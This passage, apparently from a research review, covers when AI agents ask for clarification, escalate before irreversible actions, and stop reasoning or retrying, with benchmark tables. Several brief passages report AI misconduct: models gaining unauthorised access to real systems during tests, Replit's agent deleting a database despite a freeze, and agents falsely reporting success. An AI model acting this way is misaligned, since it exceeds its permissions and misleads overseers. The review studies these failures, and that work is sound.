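| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
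| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in solved tasks overstates how badly the agents judge when to ask, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that notices each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, notices all four in only 13% of attempts. The share of gaps the agents asked about is a fairer measure, but it is still low. They failed to ask about at least 39% of the gaps in database tasks and at least 64% in software tasks, and around half or more of their questions were not about any missing information. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

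Most gaps become visible only during the work, so a round of questions at the start would miss most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions that covered the gaps. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software tasks.

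*iPrefBench* (2026) found the same two weaknesses in agents that operate phones. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the information that only the user could supply, and between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. Users of such an agent would answer some unnecessary questions and still get results based on guesses.

### Before a step that cannot be undone

An error does more harm if nobody can reverse it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that asking a question carries a penalty of 1, restoring a file from the trash a penalty of 2, and losing it for good a penalty of 100. Under the escalation rule, an agent should ask before moving the file to the trash only if it is less than 50% sure. It should ask before deleting the file permanently if it is less than 99% sure. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore move the file to the trash without asking, but ask before deleting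 it permanently.

When an agent should ask also depends on whether its actions can be undone. While it is only reading and drafting, waiting does little harm and lets it gather evidence, as in the database tasks where the gaps appeared along the way. In Shaikh's simulation, where continuing had little downside, the best policy escalated early only if the estimated chance of success was below a threshold of 2–8%. At the last step, when no more evidence could arrive, the threshold rose to 75%. For an agent that acts in the world, the corresponding moment is just before the first action it can't undo. By asking then, the agent can use the most evidence while the reply can still prevent the harm, although asking sooner is better if a wrong assumption would waste hours of work.

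Models respond to irreversibility when asked about it. Pochampally gave ten models short scenarios in matched pairs, such as moving a thumbnail to the trash and deleting it permanently. The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. Some of this drop may be due to other differences, since more than half of the pairs testing reversibility or stakes also changed something else.

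All ten models chose to ask less often when they had to act with tools than when they judged a proposed action in the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the acting models also saw no proposed action and no mention of permission. Still, a model's answers about when it would ask are a poor guide to its behavior when carrying out tasks.

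*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that end in one irreversible confirmation. In one, a colleague's email asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The client's record says she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but the session's page lists the tub at 40 °C. A careful assistant would check before booking. Six models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, confirmed the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of such tasks, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the user's instruction stated the conflict in one sentence, the rate fell to 1.1–22%.

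Failure to recognise the harm explains only part of this. Zhou and colleagues questioned models about the same pages. With reasoning switched on, these models said to stop in 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of harmless ones. Of the harmful bookings they made, 81–89% were in tasks where they had said to stop.

When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the confirmation page whether the action should go ahead, harmful confirmations fell by only 5 points without reasoning and 12 points with it. The model said to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the client's details were on the booking site's own record, but in only 2–14% when it had read them earlier in an email. An agent may therefore no longer be using what it read at the start when it reaches the last step before a commitment, which is in theory the best time to ask. A check that lists the relevant facts again would probably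 work better than just asking "Are you sure?"

Some newer models are much more careful. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed none of the harmful actions, and GPT-6.1 Sol, at low reasoning effort, confirmed 3.6%. But Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 78% of the harmless versions of the same tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol only 84%, while most of the less careful models completed over 90%. In terms of the escalation rule, these two models act as if errors were very harmful, which is more appropriate for a medical booking than for a restaurant reservation.

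The rule also gives bad results if a model misjudges how much harm an error would do. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests they had been told were simulations. It found that models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic reran parts of its test with unambiguous evidence. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, though reruns suggest that this was partly luck. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated has no reason to ask before an irreversible step, however well it weighs harms.

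Developers can decide in advance which dangerous actions need a person's approval, instead of leaving that judgment to the model. When a written policy listed these actions, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly between acting and asking 97–100% of the time. But a model can still break a written rule, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database despite an explicit freeze. Software that blocks an action until a person approves it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability, but it covers only the actions that somebody thought to list.

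## Deciding when to stop

A model may waste effort by continuing when its answer is already right or when more work would not make it right. A system needs the probability that the current answer is right to recognise the first case, and the probability that more work would succeed to recognise the second. An unfinished solution may have a 5% chance of being right as it stands and a 90% chance after another page of reasoning, so a low score for the current answer is no reason to give up. The correctness probe that Subhnil and colleagues tested even tended to give higher scores to attempts that one step had ruined than to attempts that were still recoverable.

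### When the answer is already right

Reasoning models often write down a possible answer, check it, try another method and reach the same answer again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states reveal which of these intermediate answers are right. They prepared the traces of six open models as follows:

1. Split each trace into paragraphs, and start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively".
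2. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each chunk, if there is one, and compare it with the answer key.
3. Merge any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one.
4. Save the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk, with the label "right" or "wrong".

They then trained a small neural network on the labelled states from up to 1,000 problems per dataset. Right answers often far outnumbered wrong ones, so they adjusted the weight of the right answers. In many cases a linear probe did as well as any larger network.

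The probes were mostly well calibrated on new questions from the same dataset. Expected calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and 0.13–0.14 in the other three. The probes were not always well calibrated on questions from other datasets. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, a probe trained on the MATH dataset had an error of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on harder competition problems. A system that stops when the probe's probability reaches a fixed threshold would then stop at the wrong times.

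Zhang and colleagues used this Llama model and MATH to test early exit, which means cutting the reasoning off and taking the current answer. Stopping at the first answer that the probe scored above 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and reduced accuracy from 88.6% with full traces to 88.2%, a loss of about two answers in 500. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5% at a token count where the probe gave 87.4%.

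The researchers conclude that the model has information about correctness but fails to use it. The saving fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reasoning after a first answer leaves that answer unchanged. But if extra tokens carry no penalty, checking an answer that is 85% likely to be right is sensible. Long traces therefore don't prove that a model ignores the information.

Later work has found savings of similar size. A probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) kept 98% of full accuracy with 26% fewer tokens. However, *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared learned stopping rules with a fixed token limit on four models and five benchmarks, and neither was better in every case. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten early-stopping methods and counted the tokens each used for its own checks.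 No method was consistently best, and they performed worst on coding and factual questions. After a forced stop, models sometimes kept reasoning in the final answer.

### A stable answer may not be final

A model can repeat a wrong answer several times before it reaches the right one, so it is risky to interrupt it regularly for its current answer and stop once several replies agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that gave the wrong answer 37 ten times in a row on one mathematics problem. When allowed to continue, it reached the right answer, 46.

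Across two models and three sets of mathematics problems, a rule that stopped the model after 12 identical replies saved 32% of the tokens. About one stop in nine locked in an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of these 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction and only 16 saved a right answer from a later mistake. This happens partly because a request for an answer forces the model to give one, even if it has barely started reasoning. Two wordings of the request, tried at the same point in a trace, produced different replies 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% in the final third.

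Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules based on agreement, and none could save 10% of the tokens without losing more than one percentage point of accuracy. DEER, which measures the model's confidence in a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning, saved 28% and lost 0.3 points of accuracy under the same accounting. Early exit can therefore work on mathematics, but it needs a better signal than an answer that has stopped changing.

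### Seeing failure coming

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, looked for signs of failure in the written reasoning alone. They asked models whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a given logic formula. Software labelled each sentence of the reasoning by its role, such as planning, checking or backtracking, and measured how the roles followed one another. On satisfiable formulas, wrong traces cycled through the same roles more and varied less than right ones.

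The researchers set an alarm threshold on half of the problems and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo 2 13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.7% | 0 sentences |

These figures leave out how often the alarm went off on correct traces, and there is reason to suspect it did so often. In one of the main comparisons, Llama 3 8B's wrong traces averaged about 40 sentences, so a typical alarm came near the middle, but the score separated wrong traces from correct ones only near the end.

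For agents, *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much stronger signals in hidden states. In the text game TextCraft, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B predicted eventual failure after a single round with an AUROC of 0.86. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe can achieve scores like this by recognising hard tasks, the same problem that Bulut found in predictions for reasoning models. On one collection of coding runs, predicting failure from each task's failure rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.945. When they compared successful and failed runs of the same task, early monitors scored only 0.50–0.55, and hidden-state probes on two open models averaged 0.51. The signal grew as runs went on, reaching 0.60 after ten turns for a group of older Llama 3 agents. These results don't directly refute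 *Doomed from the Start*, which used different models and tasks.

Knowing that a task is hard helps in deciding whether to attempt it, but not in deciding whether to abandon one run and start another. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a limit of two million tokens. Taking tasks in turn solved 53 of 500, while choosing them by their average token use and another model's record on them solved 162. A real system would have to estimate the token use. In a similar replay with another model, abandoning runs early helped only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached 0.84–0.93.

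### Tasks that nobody could complete

Some tasks are impossible from the start. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) created 1,036 such tasks by taking tasks that three models had completed and removing the tools all three had used. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. Each agent was prompted to judge first whether the task was feasible, and to reply with a stop signal if it was not. The table shows five of the nine models.

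| Model | Success on the original tasks | Carried on with impossible ones | Tokens used, relative to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 4.5 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 5.0 times |

The models that completed the most feasible tasks were not the best at stopping. Pairs in which one model planned and another carried out the plan did better, continuing in only 2.6–19.6% of cases. The planner has to list the tools it needs before either model uses them, which probably reveals when one is missing.

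Models may do worse without such an explicit instruction to check. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), models recognised that a planning task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 episodes. At least 13 of those 32 involved a single task, in which no gripper could pick up a ball. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026), a reasoning model did not abstain on 28 unsatisfiable formulas of one type. It reached its limit of 16,384 tokens on all 28 and got one right.

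A model can say "impossible" more often without getting better at detecting impossible problems. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed to call a problem unsolvable because it looked hard. Most stopped recognising infeasible problems when the prompt no longer offered an explicit way to say that a problem had no solution.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models abstain. In *TRIAGE* (2026), ten models planned how to spend a token budget, and extended reasoning raised the average share of unanswerable questions they left out from 26% to 47%. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models abstained less well than the versions without reasoning training, and tended to write even more when they should have stopped. A model may also detect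 that a question is unanswerable and continue anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) proposes that a model first decide whether a question is answerable, and stop reasoning if it is not.

An agent can also stop and report success when it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents that announce when they have finished, false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% between models. Some agents declared the task complete after only reading data and changing nothing. These were ordinary tasks, not impossible ones, but false reports of success matter for any rule about stopping because an agent that judges its attempt successful won't try again.

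### Is one more attempt worth it?

If something reliable, such as a program's tests, can recognise success, the decision comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, *V* the value of a solved task and *c* the cost of an attempt. Another attempt is worthwhile when

$$p\,V > c$$

If a solved task is worth as much as ten attempts cost, the model should try again as long as *p* is above 10%.

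A failed attempt lowers *p* even if the model learns nothing from it. Hard tasks produce more failures than easy ones, so every failure makes it more likely that the task is hard. Suppose half of all tasks are impossible for a model, and it solves the other half with a probability of 40% per attempt. If attempts are independent, a solvable task produces *n* failures in a row with probability 0.6ⁿ, and an impossible one always does. Bayes' rule then gives

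$$P(\text{solvable} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6^n}{0.5 \times 0.6^n + 0.5}$$

Multiplying this by 0.4 gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The last column of the table is based on a different assumption, that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use this assumption as a neutral starting point, and it gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success.

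| Failures so far | Task is solvable | Next attempt succeeds | Next attempt succeeds, all rates equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| 2 | 26% | 10.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 18% | 7.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 11% | 4.6% | 17% |

With a threshold of 10%, the model should stop after three failures if half of all tasks are impossible. If all success rates are equally likely, it should make eight attempts before considering stopping. Whether three failures justify stopping therefore depends on how often the model solves tasks of this kind. Looking further ahead wouldn't change either decision, because more failures can only lower the estimated chance of success.

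Failures are mainly evidence that the same kind of attempt will fail again. Bulut had two small models restart mathematics problems with increasing token limits. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that Ministral 3 3B solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma 4 E4B's share stayed at 10–12%. Four failures with a short limit would be little evidence about Ministral's chances with a long one.

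Changing the method can matter just as much. Sourav and Balwani tested two prompts on 52 formulas that Llama 3 70B had wrongly called satisfiable. A general request to try again corrected six of the answers, while a prompt telling the model to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions corrected 44. They tested the second prompt only on formulas they knew to be unsatisfiable, so it may have worked partly by pushing the model towards that answer. Still, a system that gave up after several ordinary retries would have abandoned many tasks that the model could solve with a different instruction.

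### Stopping too early

Even a correct stopping rule abandons some solvable tasks. In the example where half the tasks are impossible, three attempts at each of 1,000 tasks solve 392 of the 500 solvable ones and miss 108. Trying all 608 unsolved tasks a fourth time would solve about 43 more. That is worthwhile if a solved task is worth twenty attempts, but not if it is worth ten.

Monitors that interrupt agents have the same problem. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read a coding agent's three most recent steps and stop runs that seemed likely to fail. A monitor lowers the cost per solved task only if the fraction of the original spending it saves is greater than the fraction it adds in monitoring costs plus the fraction of successful runs it stops by mistake. A large model can be too expensive to use as a monitor. On one benchmark, monitoring with GPT-5.6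 Sol cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 total cost of the runs themselves.

Liang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to stop at most 5% of successful runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it stopped 1.0% of them on one benchmark and 27.8% on another, possibly because longer runs are checked more often and so have more chances to set off the alarm. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) also sets its alarm at a fixed rate of wrongly stopped runs. Such a rate needs rechecking on new kinds of task.

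On the benchmark with the 27.8% rate, the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have solved their tasks. Total spending fell by about 45%, so the cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%. This is a good trade if there are plenty of other tasks to spend the money on. If somebody needed those 40 solutions, it is a bad trade unless the system hands the stopped tasks to a person or a stronger model.

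Models may also give up early without any monitor. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens in failed attempts at the easiest level of problems and 73,900 at the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 31,300 to 19,900. The paper suggests that the models abandon lines of reasoning sooner on hard problems. Stopping sooner may be correct if more work would not have helped, but testing this would require making the models continue past the point where they stopped.
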